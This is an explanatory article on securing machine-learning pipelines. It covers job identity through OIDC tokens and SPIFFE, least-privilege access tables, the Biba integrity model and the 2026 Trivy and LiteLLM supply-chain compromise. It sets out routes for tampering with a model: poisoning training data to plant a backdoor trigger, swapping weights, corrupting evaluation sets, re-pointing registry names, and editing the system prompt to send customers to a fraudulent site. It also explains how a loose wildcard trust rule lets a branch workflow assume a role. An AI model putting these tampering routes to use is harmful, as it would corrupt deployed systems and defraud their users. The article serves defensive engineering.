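# Identity checks and access policy in machine-learning pipelines, from training to deployment

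## From training to deployment: the steps, the principals and the places where a model can be altered

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training on data. Companies usually run training as part of a pipeline, an automated sequence of jobs that turns code and data into a deployed model. Each job is a program with permission to read some files and write others, so anyone who controls a job can alter what it writes, and every later job builds on the alteration.

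Software companies have long handled ordinary programs this way, a practice called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment). Developers merge their changes often, automated tests run on each change, and further jobs package the result and send it to the machines that serve customers. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), adds continuous training for machine learning, in which new data triggers another round of preparation, training, validation and deployment. If a company automates the whole loop, a new model can reach customers before any employee has looked at it.

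A machine-learning pipeline needs a way to establish which principal is acting. A principal is any person, job or AI agent that the system can identify and give permissions to. The pipeline also needs an access policy, which sets out what each principal may do to each file and under what conditions. Whether these controls stop tampering depends largely on where in the pipeline it happens.

### What each stage takes in and produces

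OpenSSF divides a model's life cycle into nine stages, while *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design for recording a model's history, uses four. Five are enough to follow a model from raw data to customers: data preparation, training, testing, release and deployment. Artifacts pass between these stages. An artifact is a file or set of files that a pipeline takes in or produces, such as a dataset, a set of weights or a test report.

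Data preparation turns raw records into a training dataset. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) divides it into collection and cleaning, and cleaning includes removing improperly gathered records. For a language model, preparation also includes splitting the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model works on.

Training takes in that dataset, the training code, its settings and often an existing model to start from. The job draws a small random batch of examples, measures the model's error on the batch with a loss function L, and moves the weights w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

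w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The job repeats the step many times and writes out a new set of weights. Each batch slightly changes weights throughout the model, so the effect of a malicious example is spread across weights that also encode everything else the model has learned.

Testing runs the new candidate weights on an evaluation set that was not used in training and produces a report of scores. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that this typically assumes the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker has no reason to stay within that distribution.

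The inputs to release are the candidate and its report, and the output is a decision about promotion, which means moving a specific version to the next stage. A gate is an automatic check that must pass before promotion. Deployment then copies the promoted weights to production servers, where serving software loads them with a configuration file and a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every user message. New data from users return to data preparation, and the cycle starts again.

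### A customer-support model

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters for customer support. It downloads the published weights and trains them further on its own support conversations. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 16 GB, split across four files. This size and file count are realistic. isiroai's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct TIC*, a compressed version of a Meta model, lists the raw weights as 16.06 GB, and positron-ai's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, an unmodified copy of the same Meta model, has four weight files.

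Four jobs do the company's work, and they share six stores:

| Job | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | source code; training data (raw conversations) | training data (cleaned set) |
| train | source code; training data | candidate registry |
| evaluate | source code; candidate registry; evaluation set | test reports |
| release | source code; candidate registry; test reports | production registry |

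A registry keeps successive versions of a model and lets users attach names to them. The production servers load whichever version is named "current" in the production registry. The source code store holds the scripts for all four jobs, the system prompt and the serving configuration. The release job copies the prompt and configuration across with the weights. The train job fetches the base model from a public hub, a site that distributes models.

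Ana writes the training code and starts training runs. Ben reviews changes to the code before they enter the store. Chika reads the test reports and approves releases. The jobs move weights from one store to another, so the jobs need their own permissions. An attacker who takes over the release job can write to production without impersonating Chika.

### Identities, digests and signatures

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing it to use a system's resources. One of NIST's definitions of *authorization* is granting or denying access rights. When the train job sends a request to write to the candidate registry, authentication verifies that the request comes from the train job, and authorization determines whether the job may write there. Either can fail while the other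 works. A thief who logs in with Ana's password defeats authentication, even though the access policy works as its author intended. If the train job can write to the production registry, it has too much access, even though it has been identified correctly.

Neither control checks the contents of the files, so pipelines use a hash function, which turns a file into a short output of fixed length called a digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies several hash functions, including SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest, or a file that matches a digest chosen beforehand. positron-ai publishes the SHA-256 digest of each of its four weight files, with the identifier of the exact version in Meta's repository that they came from. Anyone who has downloaded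 the 16 GB of files can recompute the digests and compare them with the published ones. A match shows that the downloaded files are the same as the ones positron-ai listed, but those may themselves be bad. It also shows little if the person who replaced the files could edit the page that lists the digests.

Public-key signatures address that weakness. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out a scheme in which the signer holds a private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer runs the file's digest and the private key through an algorithm to get the signature. A verifier recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since. Signing formats for models extend this to many files at once. The scheme depends on the private key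 staying secret, as the standard warns. The signature also covers only the file's bytes, so if the train job produces weights from poisoned data and signs them as usual, the signature is still valid.

### Six routes for tampering

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (2025), Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues compare the supply chains of open-source software and open models. They mark the same eight points of attack on both, from an unauthorized change in the source to a compromised registry, with "train" replacing "build" and "model hub" replacing "package registry" for models. They report that attackers have already used some of these points. The customer-support pipeline also has an evaluation set and a system prompt, which their comparison does not show separately, and it has six routes of attack.

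The attacker can poison the training data. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general poisoning, in which malicious records degrade the model, from a backdoor, in which the records carry a trigger pattern. A model with a backdoor gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. At the support company, the attacker may not need to break in, because the raw data is customer conversations and any customer can start one. The genuine prepare job would process the attacker's text while acting within its permissions.

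Changing the training code gives an attacker finer control. A malicious change that Ben misses in review, or a compromised library that the training script imports, could make the train job start from a different base model or mix in the attacker's own examples. Ben's review does not help if the attacker controls the machine that runs the job, because another process can then write the weights while the repository still holds exactly what Ben approved.

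Someone with write access to a registry can swap a model's weights without tampering with training. Replacing one of the four files may be enough, since the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the manipulation of single snapshots or shards among its 22 supply-chain threats. It also lists malicious adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) raises the same possibility for brain-computer interfaces, whose devices pull model updates from a registry. If the swap comes after testing, comparing the digests of the tested and deployed files exposes it. This comparison doesn't detect poisoned data or changed code, because in those cases the evaluate job tested the same bad weights that were deployed.

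An attacker can corrupt the evidence about a model without changing the model by deleting the test questions that a bad candidate fails. Copying the test questions into the training data also makes the results misleading, because the candidate has already seen the answers. Editing the finished report is a cruder way to achieve the same result. After any of these attacks, Chika may approve the release in good faith.

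Re-pointing a version name is harder to detect than any change to a file. The attacker moves "current" to a candidate that failed its tests, or to an old release with a known fault. Every file still matches its own digest, and the old release may still have a valid signature because it was once a genuine release. Only a comparison with the digest Chika approved would reveal the move.

Last, the attacker can change the system prompt or the serving configuration. One added line could instruct the support model to send customers who want refunds to a fraudulent site. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who pairs an unmodified model with altered wrapper code and metadata, then re-uploads the bundle for others to trust as official. It adds that the usual integrity measures rarely cover templates and configuration metadata. A signature over the weights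 alone would still verify after these changes.

Stealing a model requires read permission rather than the write permission needed for tampering, and it leaves the files unchanged, so checking digests won't reveal it. Duddu and colleagues include both attackers who obtain an identical copy and attackers who build an imitation from the model's answers. Registry controls don't stop the imitators, who may be ordinary users. The support company's base model is free to anyone, so a thief would want whatever fine-tuning added, which could include customers' details. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite work in which models memorized sensitive training data such as credit card numbers. An attacker can also tamper with the training data to make this kind of leak easier, by adding poisoned records designed to help work out later which records the model trained on.

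Attacks through the input belong in neither group. *SecMLOps* (2026) lists adversarial examples, inputs crafted to fool a model, among the threats in the deployment phase. They work on an unaltered model, and a perfect record of how the model was made would not prevent them.

### Why ordinary software is easier to protect

When Ana changes forty lines of the training script, Ben can read them, but nobody can review the resulting model that way. Fine-tuning may shift billions of weights by small amounts, and no reviewer can tell from a list of those shifts which ones make the model more polite and which install a backdoor. Reviewers therefore rely on tests, which a model with a hidden behaviour can pass.

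Ordinary software also has a second line of defence, the reproducible build. If two parties compile the same source and get the same bytes, either can check the other's work without trusting it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) report that over 96% of packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass its continuous rebuild tests, even though the tests deliberately vary the build environment. They then looked for the equivalent in quantized models, copies in which a conversion program has rounded each weight to fewer bits, often about four, so that the model runs on smaller machines. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in one popular format, 198 contained weights, and none of those included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion under their protocol and know that any mismatch meant something was wrong.

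That zero mainly reflects missing records, since the file format has no field for the build environment. On four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they added a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and, for some models, the exact recipe for each block of weights, seven of eight files came out identical on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The compiler setting determines whether a multiplication and an addition are rounded once or twice. That tiny difference can change the scale the program uses for a group of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

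Training is much harder to repeat exactly than quantization, which is a short conversion with a fixed input. Batches arrive in random order, and processors that add thousands of numbers in parallel can round the total differently from one run to the next. Engineers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower training, but few do. A second run from the same data and code will usually produce a model that behaves much like the first but has a different digest, so a mismatch does not show that either model was altered.

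Most companies don't repeat a training run just to check it, because it costs too much. Rebuilding a typical software package takes minutes, while a training run can occupy expensive hardware for days or, with the largest models, months. Without such a check, cheating can go unnoticed. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that a contractor who trains a model for someone else can shorten or omit steps to save money.

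The object to protect also keeps changing. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning may replace only some of the parameters, and that a deployed system may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates on the fly. The system that answers a customer may therefore never have existed as a single file that someone could sign. Even in the simpler case of the support company, Chika cannot check the candidate model by reading it and cannot afford to have it retrained. Apart from the test scores, the approval therefore has to rest on evidence of which job wrote those four files and what inputs it used.

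## How a pipeline job proves who it is

Chika's approval depends on knowing which job wrote the four weight files, so the candidate registry needs proof that an upload comes from the train job. The job can't type a password or touch a security key as a person would, because it runs unattended, often on a machine that did not exist an hour earlier.

To let a job prove its identity, engineers usually store a secret where the job can read it, have the platform that runs the pipeline confirm the job's identity, or run a separate identity service that inspects the machine and the program. Their choice determines what an attacker has to steal or take over to pass as the train job.

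### Static secrets

A static secret is a long-lived password, key or token. An administrator creates it once and saves it in the pipeline's settings. The platform copies it into the job's environment variables, which are named values that every program in the job can read. The job sends the secret with each request. The registry can check that the secret is valid, but not who sent it.

*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) lists the usual problems with static secrets. Administrators give one secret broad permissions so it works for many jobs. Several pipelines share it, which makes it hard to trace an action to a job, and replacing it takes manual work across teams. Copies remain in logs and command histories. Software such as HashiCorp Vault can generate fresh secrets on demand, but Avirneni still counts this as a static model because nothing checks the job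 itself when it runs.

If the support company's four jobs share one key, the registry cannot distinguish the prepare job from the release job, and a leak from either exposes production. Separate keys limit the damage, but someone who copies the train job's key can still upload weights from a laptop six months later, and the access log will record the upload as the train job's.

### Tokens from the pipeline platform

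The platform that starts a job records the repository, the branch and the person who started the run. It can put those facts into a short-lived signed token using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). Cloud providers exchange the token for temporary credentials, an arrangement called OIDC federation.

Suppose the support company keeps its code on GitHub, runs its jobs with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, and stores its registries on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A workflow file in the repository defines each job. The train job gets access to the candidate registry in six steps:

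1. Ana starts the train workflow. Its file contains a setting that allows the job to request an identity token. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, this setting does not give the job write access to anything else.
2. The job sends a request to GitHub's token service and names AWS as the audience, meaning the service that should accept the token.
3. GitHub fills in the other claims, as the fields of the token are called, from its own record of the run and signs the result. The job cannot choose which repository or branch appears there.
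4. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants. A role is a set of permissions that AWS lends to any principal that satisfies the role's trust rule.
5. AWS verifies GitHub's signature, checks that the token has not expired and compares the claims with the trust rule.
6. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials, which the job uses to write to the registry.

Once decoded, the main claims in the train job's token might look like this:

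| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the address of GitHub's token service | issuer |
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | audience |
| `sub` | `repo:support-co@5120/support-model@7743:ref:refs/heads/main` | subject: owner, repository and branch, with ID numbers |
| `workflow_ref` | `support-co/support-model/.github/workflows/train.yml@refs/heads/main` | workflow file and its branch |
| `sha` | `3f9c07be…` | commit, the exact version of the code |
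| `actor` | `ana` | account that started the run |
| `runner_environment` | `self-hosted` | the company's own machine |
| `run_id`, `run_attempt` | `88213`, `1` | which run, and which try |
| `iat`, `exp` | `1796461200`, `1796461500` | issue and expiry times, in seconds |

The token expires 300 seconds after it is issued, as does a sample token that GitHub publishes. This means someone who finds an old token in a log cannot use it.

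GitHub recently added the ID numbers to the subject. Without them, if the support company gave up the name `support-co`, a stranger could register it, create a repository called `support-model` and obtain tokens with the same subject. GitHub includes the numbers by default for repositories created after July 15, 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format until someone opts in, or renames or transfers them. The company then has to update its trust rule, because a rule that matches the old format exactly will reject the new one.

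### What the trust rule lets in

GitHub uses the same issuer for every customer's jobs, and any job can request a token with AWS as the audience. A trust rule that tested only the issuer and the audience would therefore admit other customers' jobs. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* describes a partial safeguard. AWS rejects a new or edited trust rule for GitHub unless the rule tests either the subject or `job_workflow_ref`, a claim that identifies a reusable workflow. AWS doesn't check existing rules until someone edits them.

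A rule can test the subject and still be too loose. These two conditions differ only at the end:

```
exact:     repo:support-co@5120/support-model@7743:ref:refs/heads/main
wildcard:  repo:support-co@5120/support-model@7743:*
```

GitHub explains that the wildcard admits any branch, pull request merge branch or environment in the repository. Suppose an attacker has the password of a developer who can create branches but can't merge into `main`. The attacker creates a branch called `test-1` and edits its workflow file to upload weights of their choosing. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a genuine token whose subject ends in `refs/heads/test-1`. AWS grants the workflow the train job's role under the wildcard rule, and Ben never sees the change. AWS would refuse the request if the rule were exact. Boost Security, a security company, warns similarly about roles open to a whole organization,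 since any member with write access to one repository can run a workflow that assumes the role.

The exact rule still does not distinguish between the company's own jobs, because the subject in the table identifies a repository and a branch, and all four jobs run from that branch. If someone altered the prepare job to request the train job's role, its token would satisfy the rule.

One remedy is to assign each job a GitHub environment, a named group of settings whose name then appears in the subject. However, the environment name replaces the branch name, so a workflow on `test-1` could declare the `train` environment and get the right subject unless the company restricts which branches may use that environment. GitHub recommends such protection rules. Administrators can also have GitHub include the path of a reusable workflow in the subject. Since February 2026, trust rules can test selected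 GitHub-specific claims directly (AWS, 2026).

A precise rule would keep out the attacker on `test-1`, but it would not protect against malicious code already running inside the train job. If the training script imports a compromised library, that library can request a token the same way the script does, and every claim in the token will be true.

### SPIFFE identities

Some programs have no CI/CD platform to confirm their identity, such as the serving software or a training program that a cluster scheduler started. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying such programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE identifies workloads, meaning pieces of software that each run in a particular configuration for a single purpose.

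Each workload has a SPIFFE ID, such as `spiffe://support.example/train`. Here `support.example` is the trust domain, the group of workloads whose identity documents can be verified against the same root keys. SPIFFE's guidance is to use separate trust domains for environments with different security practices, so the support company might keep its laboratory machines out of the production domain. Workloads in two domains can still verify each other's identities if the domains exchange public keys.

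Before the train program can get its identity, an administrator writes a registration entry that links the SPIFFE ID to a list of required properties, called selectors. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a check on the machine, called node attestation, and a check on the program, called workload attestation. Elsewhere in pipeline security, "attestation" means a signed statement about an artifact.

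SPIRE checks a machine's identity when a SPIRE agent starts on it. On AWS, the agent gets an identity document from the cloud and sends it to the SPIRE server, which confirms it with AWS. On other machines, the agent may prove the machine's identity using a private key in a security chip. The server then gives the agent an identity of its own and the registration entries for the workloads the agent is authorized to serve.

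The agent checks the train program when the program contacts it through a local connection. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* states that the program supplies no password or token. The agent identifies the calling process through the operating system and looks up its properties. These may include the user ID, the file path or, on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, the program's service account. Avirneni adds the hash of the container image, the package that holds a program with its libraries. If the properties match a registration entry, the agent returns the identity document, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document).

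An SVID is usually either a certificate with a private key or a signed token like GitHub's. A program can use the private key to prove its identity without sending the key to anyone, but an eavesdropper could reuse a token until it expires, so SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible. Tokens are still useful with cloud providers, since AWS can treat the SPIRE server as an issuer and apply a trust rule to the SPIFFE ID. The sample token in Avirneni works this way and is valid for an hour.

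| | Static secret | OIDC token | SPIFFE identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | possession of the secret | the platform's record of the run | checks on the machine and the program |
| Lifetime | until someone replaces it | minutes | short, with automatic renewal |
| Who can pass as the job | anyone with a copy | anyone who can run a workflow that fits the trust rule | any program that fits the selectors |

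Avirneni prefers SPIFFE, partly because OIDC claims differ between platforms. GitHub's token can identify a workflow file, for example, while GitLab's supplies a job number. A trust rule based on these claims may stop working when a team reorganizes its pipeline. In *Do Your CI/CD Pipelines Need Identities?*, Davé (2025), who works for an identity vendor, treats the two as complements, recommending OIDC when a hosted CI/CD service needs cloud access and SPIFFE for machines that a company runs itself. This division suits the support company, whose train job needs the company's own GPUs but whose release job could run on GitHub's machines.

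An attacker who controls the operating system of a runner, the machine that executes pipeline jobs, can still obtain SPIFFE identities. The program check depends on answers from the operating system, and the agent keeps the identity documents of that machine's workloads in memory. Avirneni's claim that SPIFFE stops compromised runners from impersonating privileged identities is therefore too strong. However, the attacker gains only the identities available on that machine, not the whole company's, because the server sends each agent only the entries it is authorized for.

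### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026 attackers used a tampered version of the security scanner Trivy to steal a static secret and publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that programs use to call more than 100 language-model services. Trivy is an open-source tool from Aqua Security that many pipelines run to look for known flaws.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow to steal a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) suggests that the attackers may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. On March 19 they released Trivy 0.69.4, which ran malicious code alongside the real scanner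 and was available for about three hours.

*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the latest version of the Trivy scanner every time it ran, without specifying a version or checking a digest. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment on the CI/CD service CircleCI, and that this environment held the release credentials as static secrets. Trivy could therefore read the token for publishing to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, even though it did not need it.

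On March 24 the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, soon afterwards, 1.82.8. Both contained code that collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from the machines that installed them. Proulx (2026) reported that the code in the second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions and estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Each stolen credential could expose another project to the same attack, and PyPI links a similar compromise of the package telnyx to the same Trivy breach.

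Accounts of the event differ in several ways:

- **Duration.** LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives about 5.5 hours, apparently because it counts until PyPI deleted the files. PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks its figure down into stages, so its number is probably the most reliable.
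- **Route.** LiteLLM's notice raised the possibility that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, while also pointing to Trivy. PyPI, Dholakia and Jaff all attribute the uploads to credentials exposed through Trivy. Xygeni identifies the way in as Trivy's GitHub Action, a reusable workflow step, whereas Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found the package installed by a script.
- **Scale.** SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counts more than 2,500 potentially exposed organizations and puts 95% of the affected ones before the PyPI uploads, during a five-day collection run. That run would have begun around the day of the Trivy release, so the total may include victims who never installed the bad LiteLLM versions.

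Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented the uploads from happening the way they did. If the scan picked up Trivy 0.69.4 during the three hours it was available, the attackers held a working PyPI token for at least four and a half days before they used it. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system instead lets the publishing job exchange an OIDC token for a short-lived upload token. The attackers would have had no long-lived PyPI token to steal, and an upload from their own machine would have failed. Nobody would have needed to replace a token after the breach either, a task that Aqua had got wrong three weeks earlier.

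LiteLLM could not simply have switched on Trusted Publishers, because it was using CircleCI, which is not among the platforms PyPI lists as supported (GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState). It has since adopted Trusted Publishers through GitHub Actions.

The change would not have blocked every way to publish malware. If the malicious scanner ran inside a job with permission to publish, it could have requested an upload token, so Dholakia and Jaff also moved tests, scans and releases into separate environments. The attackers also controlled a GitHub account with enough access to deface 15 of the organization's repositories, according to Proulx. They might have used such an account to change the release workflow so that it published the malware under the workflow's genuine identity. The attackers released the bad version of Trivy in a similar way, using a compromised service account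 to trigger Aqua's own release automation, which built and distributed it. PyPI recommends that maintainers require a person to review each deployment, so that a hijacked workflow cannot publish without approval.

### Where training strains the model

Publishing a package takes minutes and usually happens on one machine. Fine-tuning the support model may take ten hours, and the job has to write its results at the end, long after its first OIDC token has expired. AWS's temporary credentials also usually expire after an hour unless an administrator allows more. While the GitHub job is running, it can request another token and repeat the exchange. However, many companies use the GitHub job only to submit work to a cluster, and once that job ends, the training program cannot request a GitHub token. An engineer under pressure may then put a static key on the cluster.

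SPIFFE handles long runs better because the program can fetch a new identity document from the local agent before the old one expires. A short lifetime limits how long someone can use a credential after copying it elsewhere, but malicious code inside the training program can keep renewing its credentials for the full ten hours. If the run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained weights), the new process can prove its own identity but not who wrote the checkpoint.

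Larger models train on many machines at once. SPIFFE allows a single workload to span many machines, so 64 training processes could share the ID `spiffe://support.example/train`. The registry could then confirm that an upload came from the training run, but not which machine sent it. The company could give each process its own ID and allow only one to write to the registry, but the other 63 could still alter the model. Usually, each machine computes an update from its share of the data, and the system averages the updates at every step. A single compromised machine can therefore influence all the weights through its ordinary messages to the others.

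Notebooks make it hard to distinguish a person from a job. A notebook is an interactive document in which a researcher runs code a few lines at a time, usually under the researcher's own account. If SPIRE identifies programs by user ID, everything that runs under Ana's account receives the same identity, including the reviewed training script, an experiment Ana just typed and a malicious library. A stricter selector, such as the container image's hash, helps little because the image stays the same when Ana runs new code. The company can let notebooks write to a separate experimental store and accept candidates only from the train job. Ana would then have to move a promising experiment into the repository, where Ben can review it, and run it again.

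Shared GPU clusters run different teams' jobs on the same hardware. SPIFFE relies on whoever runs the cluster to stop a malicious workload from stealing another's credentials. The 2026 malware attacked this kind of isolation. The tampered Trivy action read secrets from the memory of running jobs. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko report that when the LiteLLM malware ran on a Kubernetes cluster with a usable service account token, it tried to start a privileged program on every machine, with access to that machine's whole file system. If the token's permissions allowed this, one bad library in one team's training job could expose the identities of every job on the cluster.

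*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of ten practitioners from eight organizations. The participants identified workload identity as a central gap, because a company that cannot tell which workload ran a build has little reason to trust the result. They pointed to inconsistent OIDC behaviour and unclear identity models. Ten people are too few to show how common the problem is, but the LiteLLM uploads fit their description, since PyPI accepted a valid token and could not tell that it had not come from the official pipeline. The participants wanted registries to verify identity before accepting an upload, and they also discussed signed statements for individual training steps. At the support company, the candidate registry would accept weights only from the train job and would reject them from Ana's notebook, even though Ana is a trusted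 employee.

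## What each identity may read, change and run

A registry that can recognize the train job still needs rules about what the job may do there. Those rules make up the access policy, which works as a function of four inputs:

decision(principal, action, artifact, context) = permit or deny

The action might be reading a file, adding or deleting a version, or starting a job. The context includes details such as the branch the job runs from.

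A sound policy denies requests by default, so a request succeeds only if a rule permits it. Suppose the support company adds a seventh store. No job can use it until someone writes a rule, and a forgotten rule soon shows up as a failed job. If the policy permitted requests by default, a forgotten rule would leave the store open to every job, and nobody would notice because no job would fail.

The policy covers only the requests that are checked against it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, calls the component that decides on each request a reference monitor. The monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and provably follow the policy. If the support company builds its own checking service in front of a store, it also has to revoke the old storage keys, because a job that still holds one can bypass the service.

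### Roles, attributes and rules written as code

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and decides which principals may use it. The support company would need four roles, one for each job. This setup is easy to understand, but a company with 50 models and four jobs per model would need 200 roles to keep each model's jobs out of the other models' stores. Avirneni warns that such mappings become harder to audit as their number grows.

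Attribute-based access control compares properties of the principal, the artifact and the context when the request arrives. One rule can then cover the train jobs of all 50 models. Here is such a rule in Cedar, a policy language from AWS:

```
permit (
  principal is Job,
  action == Action::"createVersion",
  resource is CandidateRegistry
)
when {
  principal.name == "train" &&
  principal.project == resource.project &&
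  context.branch == "main"
};
```

The rule lets a train job add a version to its own project's candidate registry if the job runs from `main`. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. The attacker who edited a workflow on the branch `test-1` would be denied because the job doesn't run from `main`, and a prepare job would be denied because it isn't a train job. A train job that tried to delete a version would also be denied, because the rule covers only creation. As with the AWS trust rule, malicious code inside the genuine train job could still use the job's permissions.

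Attributes are only as reliable as the people and programs that can set them. The company should take the job's name, project and branch from signed identity claims, not from values that the job supplies. It also has to restrict who can edit the project label on a registry, because changing that label changes which jobs may write there.

Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, can check the same condition, written in its own language, Rego. In both cases the registry, or a service in front of it, sends the request details to the engine and enforces its decision. For files in AWS storage, the company would more likely use AWS's built-in permission rules, which can also test attributes.

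Engineers call this practice policy as code. Because the rules are text, Ben can review changes to them, and an automated test can confirm that they still deny the prepare job write access to production. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) recommends that companies define security requirements for policy code as they do for application code. The rules file is a target because anyone who can change it can grant themselves access.

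### What a stolen credential can alter directly

The principle of least privilege is to give each principal only the permissions its task requires. For the support company's four jobs, that produces this table:

| Job | Source code | Training data | Candidate registry | Evaluation set | Test reports | Production registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prepare | read | read, write | – | – | – | – |
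| train | read | read | write | – | – | – |
| evaluate | read | – | read | read | write | – |
| release | read | – | read | – | read | write |

The jobs need 14 permissions in all, ten to read and four to write. If they shared one account with read and write access to everything, each job would have 12 permissions, for a total of 48. That is 34 more than they need, and an attacker could use the extra ones.

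Someone who steals any job's credential can alter all six stores under the shared account, but only one store if each job has a separate account. With separate accounts, the thief would need the release job's credential to write to production, and no job's credential would let them change the source code or the evaluation set.

"Write" is still a broad permission. The train job needs to add new versions but not to overwrite or delete old ones. If the company allows only additions, a thief can upload a bad candidate but can't replace the one Chika is reviewing. The training data store needs a similar division because it holds both the raw conversations and the cleaned set. A prepare job that can write to the whole store can destroy the original records along with the cleaned copies. The company can put the two sets in separate folders with separate rules if its storage system can enforce rules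 on folders. MITRE makes the general point that a mechanism that controls only whole files can't enforce a policy about parts of a file.

Anyone who can run the release job and choose the version can change production without write access to it. MITRE therefore treats starting another program as a form of modification. At the support company, Ana needs permission to start the train job but not the release job.

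Read access also carries risk, because anyone with the prepare or train credential can read customers' conversations, and anyone with the evaluate credential can read the test questions. Separate accounts reduce this exposure but don't remove it.

### How altered data reaches production

A thief with the prepare job's credential can write to only one store, but the train job then reads from that store. MITRE defines an information transfer path as a chain in which one program reads a file and changes another, the next program reads that second file and changes a third, and so on. Tracing these paths through the access table gives each credential's indirect reach:

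| Stolen credential | Store altered directly | Other stores affected later |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | training data | candidate registry, test reports, production registry |
| train | candidate registry | test reports, production registry |
| evaluate | test reports | production registry |
| release | production registry | none |

The prepare job has the widest reach, though it is furthest from the customers. But someone who steals its credentials has less control than readers may infer from the table. The attack works only if the altered records have the intended effect in training and the resulting model passes its tests, whereas someone who steals the release job's credentials can install chosen weights immediately.

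Changing the source code affects every store except the evaluation set, because all four jobs run scripts from it. A customer typing into the chat window can affect the same four stores as someone who steals the prepare job's identity, provided the customer's text isn't removed during cleaning.

The paths also form a loop if the company keeps retraining on new conversations. Those conversations include the production model's answers, so a bad release can affect the next training set. Over several cycles, a thief with any of the four credentials could affect the same four stores.

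Tighter access rules can't remove these paths. Each step uses a permission that the job needs, so removing one would stop the pipeline.

### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba's MITRE report sets out what is now called the Biba model. Biba compares a direct threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poisoned food. Keeping a known attacker away from the victim prevents the stabbing, but preventing the poisoning also requires controlling who cooks.

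In the model, every program and file has an integrity level, written il. A file's level depends on how much harm its corruption could do, and a program's level depends partly on how much the organization trusts the program's user. These levels are separate from secrecy levels. The support company's raw conversations need a high secrecy level because they contain customers' details, but a low integrity level because any customer can write them.

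The strict version of the model has three rules:

- Program s may read file o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- Program s may change file o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- Program s₁ may start program s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

A program can therefore read only at its own level or above, and can write only at its own level or below. The proof that this blocks indirect tampering is short. At step i of a transfer path, program sᵢ reads file oᵢ and changes file oᵢ₊₁, so

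il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ)

The trust level can never rise as information passes from one file to the next, so information from a less trusted file can't reach a more trusted one, however many programs handle it in between. MITRE adds the condition that someone outside the system must have assigned the levels properly.

Under these rules, the company must either stop training on customer text or rate its production model no higher than that text. Suppose it rates raw conversations at level 1 and wants the production registry at level 3. The prepare job has to read the conversations, so its level can be at most 1, and the cleaned set it writes can't be higher. The same limit then applies to the train job, the candidate, the release job and production, so the registry can't reach level 3.

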